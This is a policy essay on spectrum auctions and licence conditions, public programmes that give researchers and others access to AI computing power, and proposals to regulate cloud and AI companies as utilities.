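The instalment plan probably did more harm than the preference for small firms. In 1999 the FCC resold the returned C-block licences to small bidders again, but it cut some of them into smaller pieces and offered no instalment plan. These better terms got the spectrum into use, and none of the winners who used the preferences had defaulted by the time of Musick's study. But more than 40 percent of the coverage they won had passed to larger firms by then.

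### More spectrum or favoured bidders?

Hazlett and Muñoz (2009) tried to measure what spectrum is worth to phone users in *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies*. They used quarterly data on mobile phone markets in 28 countries from 1999 to 2003, with revenue per minute as the price. Prices were lower where operators had more spectrum and where the market was less concentrated. In a simulation of the United States, adding 60 MHz to the existing 170 MHz cut prices by about 8 percent, which was worth $8.8 billion a year to customers.

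They then compared customers' gains with the gains from auction revenue. This revenue lets a government tax less, and economists estimate that each dollar of tax avoided saves the economy about 33 cents. In 2001, Belgium and Greece each set a high minimum price and left one of four licences unsold.

| Case | Spectrum | Effect on phone users | Benefit of the auction revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, simulated release | 60 MHz | Gain of $8.8 billion a year | $3.0 billion, once |
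| Britain, 2000 auction | 140 MHz | Gain of $39 billion, once | $11.3 billion, once |
| Belgium, unsold licence | 35 MHz | Loss of $1.3 to $2.2 billion | $136 million |
| Greece, unsold licence | 35 MHz | Loss of $1.9 to $3.0 billion | $145 million |

By these figures, withholding spectrum to raise its price does more harm than good, and so does delaying its release. A five-month delay in releasing the 60 MHz would cost American phone users more than the total benefit of the auction revenue.

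More spectrum plausibly lowered prices, since it makes a network cheaper to run, but the size of the estimated effect is doubtful. The main equations control for lasting differences between countries but not for changes over time that affected all of them. If prices were falling everywhere for other reasons while governments released more spectrum, the estimate may be too large. Many of the new licences in the data were for networks that had not opened by 2003. Hazlett and Muñoz take this as a sign that they understate the benefit, but it also makes it less clear that the new spectrum caused the lower prices.

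By one estimate, the idle C block cost customers $67 billion between 1997 and 2003, much more than anyone could have hoped to gain from helping small bidders. That figure assumes all 30 MHz was unavailable for seven years. The contested licences were equivalent to about 15 MHz nationwide, and the FCC resold many of the others in 1999, so the true loss was probably well below $67 billion. Musick cites other estimates approaching $40 billion.

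Hazlett and Muñoz's estimates also support helping newcomers. The estimated losses from the unsold licences in Belgium and Greece are 50 to 70 percent larger if a new company would have taken the licence than if the existing companies would have shared it. The FCC gave much the same reason for favouring small firms, which it hoped would force all carriers to improve. Nobody has measured whether they did, and Musick did not try to. But most of the C-block winners never became competitors, while the general release of spectrum helped create several.

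### Conditions on coverage

The highest bidder for a licence will usually build first where customers live close together, but regulators can make rural coverage a condition of the licence. Universal service programmes fund rural service through a charge on customers' bills, whereas a coverage condition lowers the bids for the licence. If a licence would be worth £500 million without the condition and the required rural masts would lose £100 million, a sensible bidder offers at most £400 million.

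Britain sold five licences for third-generation (3G) phone networks in 2000, on condition that each network reach 80 percent of the population by the end of 2007. Four operators met the deadline, but O2 had reached only about 76 percent. The regulator, Ofcom, threatened to cut four months off O2's licence, and O2 met the target within months. The penalty was small compared with the price of the licence, but the rule was easy to check and the threat was credible.

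An operator can cover 80 percent of Britain's people by serving much less than 80 percent of its land, and operators might have covered most of those people anyway. When Ofcom auctioned 4G licences in 2013, it set a stricter requirement for one of them. The holder had to provide indoor coverage to 98 percent of the UK population, and to at least 95 percent in each of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, by the end of 2017. O2 bought that licence for £550 million and met the requirement. Attaching the requirement to a single licence limited its effect on bids for the others.

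Licence holders can also meet a condition without achieving its purpose. American mobile licences required the holder to build enough of a network to serve part of the population. According to a timeline by eWeek, a technology magazine, the FCC ruled in April 2003 that NextWave had met its five-year building requirement. NextWave was still in bankruptcy, and Musick counted its contested licences as unavailable for use. The rule would have been a better test if it had measured customers served instead of equipment built.

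### Spectrum without licences

In 1985 the FCC let anyone transmit without a licence in three bands that it had already set aside for equipment such as microwave ovens. Devices had to keep their power to one watt or less and use spread-spectrum technology, which spreads a signal thinly over many frequencies so that it causes little interference and can tolerate some. The FCC had to approve each type of device but not each user, and it had taken a similar approach a few years earlier when it opened the telephone network to outside equipment.

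Users of these bands had no protection from interference, including from one another, and were not allowed to disrupt licensed services. This mattered little at short range, because a weak signal in one house barely reaches the next street.

Companies developed Wi-Fi without any plan from the FCC. NCR, a cash register maker, wanted to connect its machines without cables, and its engineers worked with other companies on a common standard. The first version, in 1997, carried two megabits a second. A version five times as fast followed in 1999, when Apple began offering Wi-Fi in laptops, and it then spread to homes, offices and cafés. Companies could enter this market without buying spectrum or asking a rival to share any, and customers could set up a network themselves.

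In April 2020 the FCC opened another 1,200 MHz, in the 6 GHz band, which gave Wi-Fi nearly five times as much spectrum as before. Power companies and telephone carriers already had licensed links there and feared interference, so most new devices must operate indoors at low power. A federal appeals court largely upheld the decision in 2021. The European Union opened only 480 MHz of the band that year.

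*Coase and WiFi* (2015), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that Coase was attacking regulators' control over who used the airwaves and for what, and that his reasoning supports a mix of licensed and unlicensed bands. Some of Coase's followers instead see unlicensed spectrum as a return to government planning. The paper seems right, because a carrier that builds thousands of towers needs protection from interference, while a home router works well enough without it.

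Deciding how much spectrum to leave unlicensed is hard because nobody bids for it, so it has no price to compare with that of licensed spectrum. Auction receipts also count as income in the federal budget, while the benefits of Wi-Fi do not, so Congress has a reason to favour auctions even where sharing might be worth more.

### American auctions after 2025

The FCC lost its general power to hold auctions when Congress let it expire on March 9, 2023. This prolonged another dispute over small bidders. In a 2015 auction, two companies that claimed small-business discounts had won over 700 of 1,611 licences. The FCC decided that DISH, a large satellite television company, controlled both of them, and refused the discounts. The companies then defaulted on 197 licences. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2026) explains that the FCC could not resell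 these licences without auction authority.

Congress ordered a sale of that spectrum in December 2024, and the FCC began it on June 2, 2026. The 200 licences had been inactive for more than ten years and covered areas with over 100 million people, including New York and Chicago (Telecompaper, *FCC starts auction of 200 5G-grade spectrum licences*). The sale raised about $3.5 billion (Stan 2026, *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B to pay for ripping out Huawei*). The FCC kept discounts for small businesses but rejected a proposal to let Native American tribes claim licences before the bidding. Large carriers had argued that early tribal claims could delay the sale and reduce the proceeds.

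The budget law of July 2025 restored the FCC's general auction authority until September 30, 2034, and required it to auction at least 800 MHz of spectrum. The Congressional Research Service reports that the government expects about $85 billion from these sales.

In the first big auction, the FCC will sell 3,248 licences for 160 MHz in the upper C-band, which satellite companies now use. Bidding starts on April 27, 2027. The current users estimate that moving will cost $4.33 billion (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*). Winners may begin service in the 75 largest markets in December 2030 and in the rest of the mainland United States in July 2031 (Forrester, 2026, *FCC*).

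## Can governments supply AI computing power to those who lack it?

A government already controls the radio frequencies it hands out, but it must buy computing power, either as chips or as time on them, in a market where individual companies now spend more than most governments could. Several governments are doing so anyway. Their machines can help many academic researchers, and the same money could pay for ordinary people to use existing AI models. Training a model to match the best private ones is mostly out of reach because it would occupy a national machine for months.

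The closest precedent is a set of American supercomputer centres from the 1980s.

### A shortage of supercomputers

American universities lost much of their access to the fastest computers in the 1970s. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of the country's academic research, ended its programme for university computing in 1972. Around the same time, IBM stopped giving universities generous discounts, partly because of Justice Department pressure.

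A panel chaired by the mathematician Peter Lax explained in its *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax 1982) that a few fields, such as fusion energy and atmospheric science, were well served because a federal agency had built a national facility for them. Researchers who had to pay for computing out of individual grants had very little. *Time* reported in 1985 that one of them, Larry Smarr of the University of Illinois, had to use an American-made Cray supercomputer in West Germany.

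The panel wanted faster machines, training, software research, and a computer network to connect it all. NSF began in 1984 by buying time on other people's supercomputers, over 5,000 hours for some 200 projects. It then asked Congress for $20 million to set up its own centres and got $41.46 million, according to *Report of the Task Force* (Bement, Kollman and colleagues, 1995), a review that NSF commissioned ten years later. Five centres were running by the end of 1986.

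The network, NSFNET, went online in 1986 to link the five centres to one another and to researchers elsewhere. It grew into the internet, according to HuffPost's *Three Decades of Making Impossible Research Possible*. Staff at the Illinois centre later wrote Mosaic, the browser that brought many people to the web. These by-products probably reached far more people than the supercomputers did, but nobody could have promised them, so they are a weak reason to expect something similar from AI centres.

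### Who got the time

Committees of computational scientists allocated the computer time. They mainly judged whether an applicant's methods suited the machine and how many hours the work needed, and relied on the reviewers who had approved the applicant's grant to judge the value of the science. A researcher could therefore win a grant for a project and then fail to get the computer time.

Requests for computing time were at least double the supply. About 8 percent of users got about 80 percent of the time. Bement and colleagues thought this was right because the centres existed for work that smaller machines could not do. But the big users changed, and none of the 24 largest projects in early 1995 had been a large project three years before.

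The review also checked the grants of 320 scientists who led substantial projects at the centres. These scientists had more NSF money than the average grantee, and reviewers had scored their proposals about the same as a random sample of other successful ones. So the centres mostly helped people who were already good at getting grants. The comparison doesn't show how much of their work depended on the centres. The review's members also included NSF staff.

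### Today's programmes

Four governments or groups of governments now run large schemes to share AI computing power. They count it in GPUs (graphics processing units), the usual name for AI chips.

| Programme | Chips | Public money | Users so far | Price to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | None of its own; partners lend theirs | $35 million over five years, for operations | About 900 research and teaching teams since 2024 | Free |
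| European Union: AI factories | 19 sites; the largest equals about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips | €2.6 billion | No common count | Free for start-ups and small firms; other companies pay |
| Britain: AI Research Resource | 6,472 in April 2026 | Over £1 billion to expand it by 2030 | About 1,000 projects in a year on the main machine | Free |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | 38,231 | About $1.07 billion for the whole mission, including other work | 190 approved projects | About 67 to 95 US cents an hour |

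The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It provides time on federal machines, along with credits, models and data from more than 25 companies and nonprofits, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). NSF made it permanent in September 2026. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the new operations centre's budget at $35 million, and Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says none of this money can be spent on research or equipment. NAIRR's size therefore depends on what its partners choose to give. The old supercomputer centres also relied on suppliers, whose discounts, equipment and staff were worth 34 to 57 percent of NSF's own contribution.

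Europe's AI factories are public supercomputers with staff who help businesses use them. Slides from the EuroHPC JU, the joint body of the EU and its partner countries that runs them, list 19 in 16 countries. The next step is up to seven much larger "gigafactories", which companies would build and own. Governments would contract to buy some of the computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) estimate the cost at €4 billion to €5 billion or more per site.

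Four of the gigafactories must start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100s each and grow to 75,000. The other three must start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. The EU will pay at most 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match its payment. Public funding could reach €10 billion, but only about €2 billion is for the opening phase. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget. In November 2026 the EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the smaller sites to February 2027 because some countries had not committed their share.

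Britain's main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain had no more public AI chips in April 2026 than in July 2025. A new machine at Cambridge began early service in August, and the government plans a twentyfold expansion by 2030, which would mean more than 100,000 of today's chips.

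In India, private cloud companies bid to supply chips, and the government pays part of the hourly price of using them for approved users instead of buying chips itself. Officials usually quote a price of ₹65 an hour, or about 67 cents, while Outlook Respawn (2026) gives a range of ₹65 to ₹92. According to the website veda.ng, the lowest bids for an H100 were between ₹134 and ₹153, presumably before the subsidy.

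### How they choose users

Like the NSF committees, each programme has to choose between applicants, and each does so differently. NAIRR accepts applications monthly. The European programme sorts them by the amount of computing requested. The operators of LUMI, a shared European supercomputer in Finland, promise a decision within four working days on requests of up to 50,000 GPU-hours, while larger requests wait for a fixed date.

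The British government's 2026 *AI open access call* offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI for large projects. Applicants review one another's proposals, and those who don't submit their reviews are disqualified. Officials then sort the proposals into three tiers and use a partial lottery to choose among strong ones. This should work better than the American lottery for mobile phone licences, because only proposals that pass expert review enter the British draw, and winners get computing time for a specific project instead of a licence they can resell.

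In India, universities, start-ups, small firms and public bodies can apply for government-supplied computing power. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and small firms, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The government also chose 12 companies from more than 500 proposals to build Indian AI models.

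Demand looks very different in Britain and India. Every British call has had more applicants than it could serve. But veda.ng, citing the *Economic Times*, reports that of the 33,099 chips Indian suppliers had committed, the programme had assigned 12,638 to users, who were running only 7,418. Most of the unused chips had not been assigned, which suggests slow approvals or too few suitable applicants more than users who didn't know what to do with their chips. Private chip rental was growing in India at the same time, so some people evidently preferred to pay more and start sooner.

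### Has anyone measured the gains?

None of these programmes seems to have published a study comparing its users with similar people who did not get access. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* describes work on dementia, air pollution and sick cows, but the university runs the machine, and some of that research might have happened without it. American officials mostly report the number of projects.

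The EU is still deciding how to measure the results of its AI investment. In 2024 its auditors criticised its weak monitoring of that investment, as heise online's *EU Court of Auditors* reported. Two years later, in a €25 million call to coordinate the AI factories, the EU was still asking applicants to come up with common measures of the factories' impact, according to the text copied by EU Funding Assistance.

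Britain could gather much better evidence at little cost. Its lottery picks some projects and rejects others of similar quality by chance, just as the Kenyan researchers assigned electricity discounts by chance. Following both groups for a few years would show what the computing time added. The study would need to track who found computing power elsewhere, and its results would not apply to proposals far above or below the lottery's cut-off. Even so, it would provide better evidence than any public computing programme has produced so far.

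### How much a frontier model takes

Public supply looks generous until one compares it with the needs of a single frontier model. Suppose a training run takes 10^26 operations, a round figure that the largest recent runs have probably passed. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so assume they average 35 percent of that:

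10^26 ÷ (0.35 × 10^15) ≈ 2.9 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 80 million chip-hours

On 10,000 chips, that takes about 8,000 hours, or eleven months. Renting the chips would cost $200 million to $240 million at $2.50 to $3 per chip per hour, which an Indian minister gave as the world market price in Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*.

The table sets this against what public programmes can offer, treating each of Isambard-AI's chips as one H100.

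| Public supply | Chip-hours | Share of one 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| Largest award in Britain's 2026 call | 1.4 million | 2% |
| Largest request allowed on Spain's MareNostrum 5 | 4.6 million | 6% |
| The whole British call | 8 million | 10% |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 48 million | 60% |
| All of JUPITER, Europe's largest AI factory, for a year | 210 million | 2.6 runs |
| One large gigafactory at full size for a year | 876 million | 11 runs |

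The Spanish figure comes from Granted AI, a grants website. The two biggest entries overstate the public sector's computing power, because JUPITER has many other users and governments will buy only part of a gigafactory's time. The calculation also covers only the final run, and a developer uses much more computing power on the experiments before it.

Private companies are committing far more money. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in a securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 70 times the most that European governments might spend on all seven gigafactories. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic's commitments run for years and much of the computing will serve paying customers. Even so, a government would have to spend many times what any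 of these programmes does to keep up with one company.

### Research, everyday use and frontier training

Public supply is best suited to academic research. An award of 1.4 million GPU-hours equals 160 chips running day and night for a year. That is enough for a university team to train a specialised scientific model or test how an open-weight model behaves when someone tampers with it. Few university teams could pay commercial rates for that much computing, so public supply probably leads to research that wouldn't otherwise happen.

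Governments still have to choose between giving many projects a little computing time and giving a few projects a lot. The British call's 8 million hours could support 160 projects of the minimum size or five of the maximum. NSF's centres chose the second approach, and most of their time went to a few big users.

Most people and businesses want to use a finished model that someone else runs for them, rather than chips. Public machines can provide this, and the Bristol centre is planning such a service. But commercial suppliers already do it on a huge scale, so a government usually has no cost advantage. The better argument for a public service is control over data. A hospital may be unwilling or legally unable to send patient records to a foreign company, and the European tender requires a gigafactory's own data to stay in the EU.

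Public machines can train large models if one project gets a big enough block of time. BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained an openly licensed language model on a public supercomputer (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*). The European tender asks gigafactories to try to provide an undivided block when governments need one for a very large model. A country could use such a block to build a respectable model of its own.

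Staying at the frontier is much harder. The government would need to repeat the training run every year or so with more chips, hire people whom AI companies also want, and turn most other users away, which conflicts with the programme's purpose of widening access. More people might benefit if the government released the resulting model for anyone to download, but they would then have access to the model rather than the machine. The model would also have to be better than the open-weight models that companies already give away.

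### Vouchers

A government can give people money to spend only on computing, instead of running machines itself. NSF considered such a scheme, called "green stamps", in the 1990s. Each NSF department would have handed out stamps with its research grants, and grantees would have spent them at whichever computing centre served them best. Supporters hoped the centres would compete for users and experts in each field would decide how much computing its research deserved.

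Bement and colleagues liked these goals but worried that if the stamps turned into ordinary cash, each scientist might sensibly spend them on a student or a desktop computer, and nobody would put together enough money for the biggest machine. This is less of a concern now, because cloud companies already own enormous machines and rent them by the hour.

India's subsidy works much like a voucher. So do the credits that NAIRR's partners donate, except that a researcher can usually spend a company's credits only with that company. Vouchers let a government stop or change its program without being left owning outdated chips.

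Vouchers for computing power don't add to the supply of chips. If suppliers have chips to spare, a voucher lets its holder rent one that would have sat idle. If all the chips are in use, the voucher mainly helps its holder outbid another buyer, perhaps a start-up with no subsidy, and some of the money goes to the supplier through higher prices. Vouchers therefore work better when buyers lack money than when chips are scarce.

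### Universal basic compute and free subscriptions

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in a 2024 podcast interview that "universal basic compute" might one day replace universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away. If people could sell their shares, the scheme would amount to a cash payment whose value fell as computing got cheaper. Large companies would probably buy the shares, as they bought the mobile phone licences that small firms had won.

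O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, argues for helping users. O'Malley, a British journalist, pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and regularly reaches the usage limit, while the $100 plan allows five times as much. If AI becomes as useful as its makers expect and remains expensive to run, richer people will be able to buy more of something like intelligence. Both conditions are uncertain. Older models have become much cheaper to use over time, so richer people may end up getting each new model only a few months before others. But that lead could matter when people compete directly, for example over jobs or in lawsuits.

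Some governments have looked at buying chatbot subscriptions in bulk. Estonia agreed in 2025 to provide ChatGPT accounts to pupils in two year groups of secondary school. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that OpenAI's chief executive and a British minister had discussed paid ChatGPT accounts for everyone in Britain, at a cost of up to £2 billion. That is about as much as the British government's entire budget for public computing up to 2030.

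At the list price of $20 a month, a year's subscriptions for a million people would cost $240 million, roughly the rental cost of the training run worked out above. A government would get a discount, but much of the money would go to people who already pay for a subscription or are happy with a free chatbot. If one recipient in four gained something they would otherwise have lacked, the subsidy would cost $960 a year at list price for each person it helped. Lifeline, the American telephone discount, had the same problem.

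Targeting subscriptions at pupils or people on low incomes would waste less than giving them to everyone. Letting people choose between chatbots would also avoid steering a whole country's habits and private conversations towards one company. Even then, a $20 subscription only sets a minimum, and people who can afford to spend $100 or $1,000 could still buy more. An account also provides only access, and E-Rate did not clearly raise test scores when it brought the internet to more classrooms.

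### Chips age quickly

Computers fall behind newer ones within a few years, and public agencies buy slowly. NSF's centre at Princeton relied on a new supercomputer from a company called ETA, and NSF closed the centre after the company failed. The other four centres had to switch mostly to parallel machines, which split a problem among many processors. These machines supplied 20 percent of the centres' computing in 1992 and 80 percent in 1995.

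The short life of chips also weakens the case for cheap loans like those that paid for rural power lines. Lending at 3 percent instead of 6 cuts yearly payments by 27 percent on a power line paid off over 25 years, but by only 8 percent on chips paid off over five.

One reply is that old computers are still useful, and another is that the purpose of having the fastest machines is early access. Bement and colleagues compared these machines to a "time machine" because they let scientists solve problems years before an ordinary computer could. That argument supports paying for new machines regularly and counts against programmes that announce one big purchase and leave the running costs to a later budget.

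Europe's plan shifts some of the risk to companies by buying computing time instead of hardware. The companies must keep their machines up to date and find other customers. But governments will pay a price agreed in advance for perhaps five years, and they will overpay if computing gets much cheaper in the meantime. The sites will not open until about 2028 at the earliest, and the tender uses a chip from 2022, the H100, as its benchmark.

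### Does public supply push out private supply?

Critics of the NSF centres said that free computing time distorted research, because scientists would use it even when a local machine would have been better value. Bement and colleagues found little evidence of this, since nearly every user also had a powerful computer of their own. Companies could also buy time at the centres. Sales fell in 1991 because three companies stopped buying time after getting their own high-performance machines, so the centres seem to have helped create private customers for such machines. Marshall reported in *The Great U.S. Supercomputer* that the centres lost scientists to rival state universities that had money and machines of their own.

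AI differs in that a large industry already rents computing power to start-ups. Giving free computing time to a university group that could never pay commercial rates takes no business from that industry, but giving it to a start-up with investors might. Britain limits this risk by requiring companies to put in some of their own money. Free computing can make up at most 45 percent of the total cost of a small firm's product development project, and at most 70 percent for earlier-stage research.

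India avoids direct competition by renting from private suppliers, and Europe hopes that its contracts will draw in more than €20 billion of private money. It is hard to know how much of that companies would have invested anyway. The European tender also lets the largest cloud companies become major customers of the gigafactories, which could help pay for the sites but leave less room for the start-ups that the gigafactories are supposed to serve. The tender calls for a plan from each site to widen its customer base over time, but sets no limit on the share that the big companies can take at the start.

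## Could cloud and AI companies be required to serve everyone on equal terms?

Governments can buy only a small fraction of the computing power that private companies own, so some lawyers want to regulate those companies much as American law regulated railways and telephone networks. Such rules look workable for cloud computing, because companies sell it by the hour and customers find it hard to change providers. They are harder to justify for AI models, because customers can usually switch to another developer.

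Two law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), give the fullest version of the proposal in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They argue for rules that take effect before any abuse. Antitrust suits deal with one company at a time and can take years, by which point the damage may be permanent. Sitaraman restated the case in October 2026, after OpenAI's Sam Altman had described a future in which intelligence is a utility like water. Sitaraman argued that utility law both restrained companies and helped industries grow, because businesses invested more readily when they could count on reliable service at a fair price.

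### Which layers are concentrated

Narechania and Sitaraman find that the AI industry is most concentrated in chips and the equipment used to make them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the smallest chips, and each machine costs up to $200 million. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced chips, and estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI chip market in 2023 ranged from 80 to 95 percent.

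Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud layer. Data centres cost too much for most newcomers, and customers who want to leave may have to rewrite their software and pay "egress fees" to take their data with them. Some businesses said they would not switch even for a 20 percent discount. Sitaraman described the model layer as "more competitive" in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

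Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon received 26 percent of it, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Their combined share rose from 61 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2025 (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025), but has since fallen back to about 61 percent. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time.

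Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. American merger guidelines treat a market with a total above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The total for the cloud market is about 1,360. The total for spending on access to AI models is about 2,830, using 2025 shares of 40 percent for Anthropic, 27 for OpenAI, 21 for Google and 8 for Meta. Those shares come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

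By this measure, the model market is more concentrated than the cloud market, but its leaders change quickly. OpenAI had half of it at the end of 2023. The case for regulating the cloud rests more on how hard it is for customers to leave a provider than on market shares. The worldwide figures cover every kind of cloud service, and the market for large blocks of AI chips may be more concentrated.

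### What the four duties would require

Narechania and Sitaraman take four main tools from utility law.

| Duty | A cloud provider would have to | A model developer would have to |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Give up either its cloud or its AI models and applications | Give up either its models or the applications built on them, such as its chatbot |
| Equal treatment | Accept all lawful customers, publish its prices, and give its own AI lab no better price or place in the queue | Offer independent applications the same models, speed and usage limits as its own |
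| Price regulation | Charge no more than a regulator's estimate of its costs plus a reasonable profit | Do the same, after deciding how much of the training cost each customer should bear |
| Interoperability | Let customers move their data out easily and make its systems work with other clouds | Use a common interface, so that an application can change models with little rewriting |

Narechania and Sitaraman see the strongest case for separation at the cloud layer. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so that they could not favour their own coal over a rival's. Such a rule is easy to police, since a company either owns the forbidden business or does not. But a separated cloud company could still favour some customers over others, so Narechania and Sitaraman would also require equal treatment.

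Separation would be a drastic change. The policy researcher Asad Ramzanali reports in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the cloud business earns 66 percent of Amazon's profits. Ramzanali thinks investors might value the cloud companies more highly as independent companies. But barring every cloud company from building models would also stop SpaceX and Anthropic from growing to rival the big three, so the rule would need an exemption for smaller providers.

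Equal treatment would end some common discounts. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) compares the cloud companies' private deals with AI labs to the secret rebates of up to 50 percent that railways gave Standard Oil. But a strict rule might also end the credits that cloud companies give start-ups, and published prices would make it easier for three big sellers to match one another's prices.

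Interoperability rules could require much more than a common interface. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that regulators could make competitors use federated learning, in which several companies train one shared model while each keeps its own data. Each company would benefit from the others' data, but rival developers seem unlikely to build a leading model this way.

### A cloud company with its own AI lab

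Google sells computing power to Anthropic, has invested in it, and competes with it through Gemini, Google's own model. If a company in this position does not have enough chips for everyone, it can put its own lab, or a lab it has invested in, ahead of other customers without anyone outside knowing.

In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had gained rights to a share of their partners' revenue and some say over their decisions, and the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) recounts another example from the report, in which a cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for leading chips so that it could serve a large developer it had partnered with. The FTC staff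 did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or order any changes in the report.

An equal treatment rule would forbid this queue-jumping, but charging everyone the same price may not be enough. Suppose an hour of chip time costs a cloud company $2 to supply, and it charges every lab $4, including its own. Each lab then spends another $1 to turn that hour into a service for its customers.

| | Rival lab | Cloud company's own lab |
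|---|---|---|
| Price of chip time | $4.00 | $4.00, paid to its own parent |
| Other costs | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Real cost to the company as a whole | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| Result if the service sells for $4.50 | Loses $0.50 | Gains $1.50 |

Lawyers call this a price squeeze. It makes most sense when the company has idle chips, because when chips are scarce the company gives up the $2 it could have made by selling the hour to its rival. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals does not break antitrust law by squeezing them, so American regulators would probably need a new law to stop it.

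Separation would remove the motive, and price regulation would limit the means. But regulated prices depend heavily on guesses. Suppose that a chip costs $40,000 to buy and install, runs 7,000 hours a year, and needs 50 cents an hour for power and staff, and that the regulator allows a 10 percent return. If the regulator expects the chip to last five years, the first-year price comes to

(40,000 ÷ 5 + 4,000) ÷ 7,000 + 0.50 = $2.21 an hour

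If the regulator expects a chip to stay useful for three years, the price is $2.98, about a third more. Nobody knows in advance how long a chip will stay useful.

Nie and colleagues propose letting state utility commissions enforce transparent prices, equal treatment and interoperability. Several states have tried to treat search engines and social media as common carriers and run into legal trouble, partly because those services tailor what they show to each user. Cloud computing is easier to meter and could be the same for everyone. But Narechania and Sitaraman point out that cloud companies are moving away from plain computing power towards specialised products, which are harder to compare.

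### A developer that cuts off a competitor

Windsurf, a start-up, made a popular coding assistant that ran by default on a version of Anthropic's model Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic, which also sold its own coding assistant, told Windsurf that it would end access to its Claude 3 Sonnet models within five days. Anthropic said it wanted to save capacity for lasting partnerships, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan added that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

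Some Windsurf users left for competitors. OpenAI's purchase later fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company.

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a bill that they believe would have protected Windsurf. It would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in prices, speed, usage limits and access to new versions. Developers could not favour companies they own or have invested in, charge customers for switching, or use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer. The main clause copies the Communications Act of 1934, so judges could draw on decades of telephone cases.

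Those cases might not settle the Windsurf dispute, because Anthropic could argue that a start-up about to be bought by its main competitor is not in the same situation as other customers. Ramzanali and Rajan would presumably answer that this is the kind of discrimination they want to stop.

Access to Claude mattered to Windsurf, but it was probably not a bottleneck in the legal sense, since Windsurf could use other models. Windsurf now offers more than 20, including Anthropic's. Much of the harm came from having only five days to adjust, and a rule requiring several months' notice would have prevented much of it without forcing anyone to supply a competitor indefinitely.

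A later case is harder to judge. In January 2026, press reports suggested that Anthropic had restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, an independent coding tool. Ramzanali and Rajan object that Anthropic was choosing which customers Cursor could serve. But xAI develops competing models, and a developer can improve its model by training it on a better model's answers, which developers' contracts generally forbid. The bill has exceptions for foreign adversaries, compliance with the law, and fraud and security, but it does not mention copying. Without an exception for copying, a neutrality rule could force a developer to help its rivals catch up.

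### What European law already requires

European law has gone furthest in making it easier to switch cloud providers. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, providers can require at most two months' notice from customers who want to leave, and normally have 30 days to complete the move. The old provider may charge for the switch only until January 12, 2027, and no more than its own costs. Providers of basic computing and storage must also help customers get comparable results from their new provider.

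Ending the fees may not free many customers. In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services were "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on powerful online platforms. Neither met the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue, but they were the two largest cloud providers in the EU, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

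On December 8, 2026, the Commission confirmed its decision to designate AWS and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), after inquiries it opened in November 2025. It found that the companies' proprietary technical features make switching difficult (Data Governance Signal, *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers for cloud computing*). Both companies have six months to comply.

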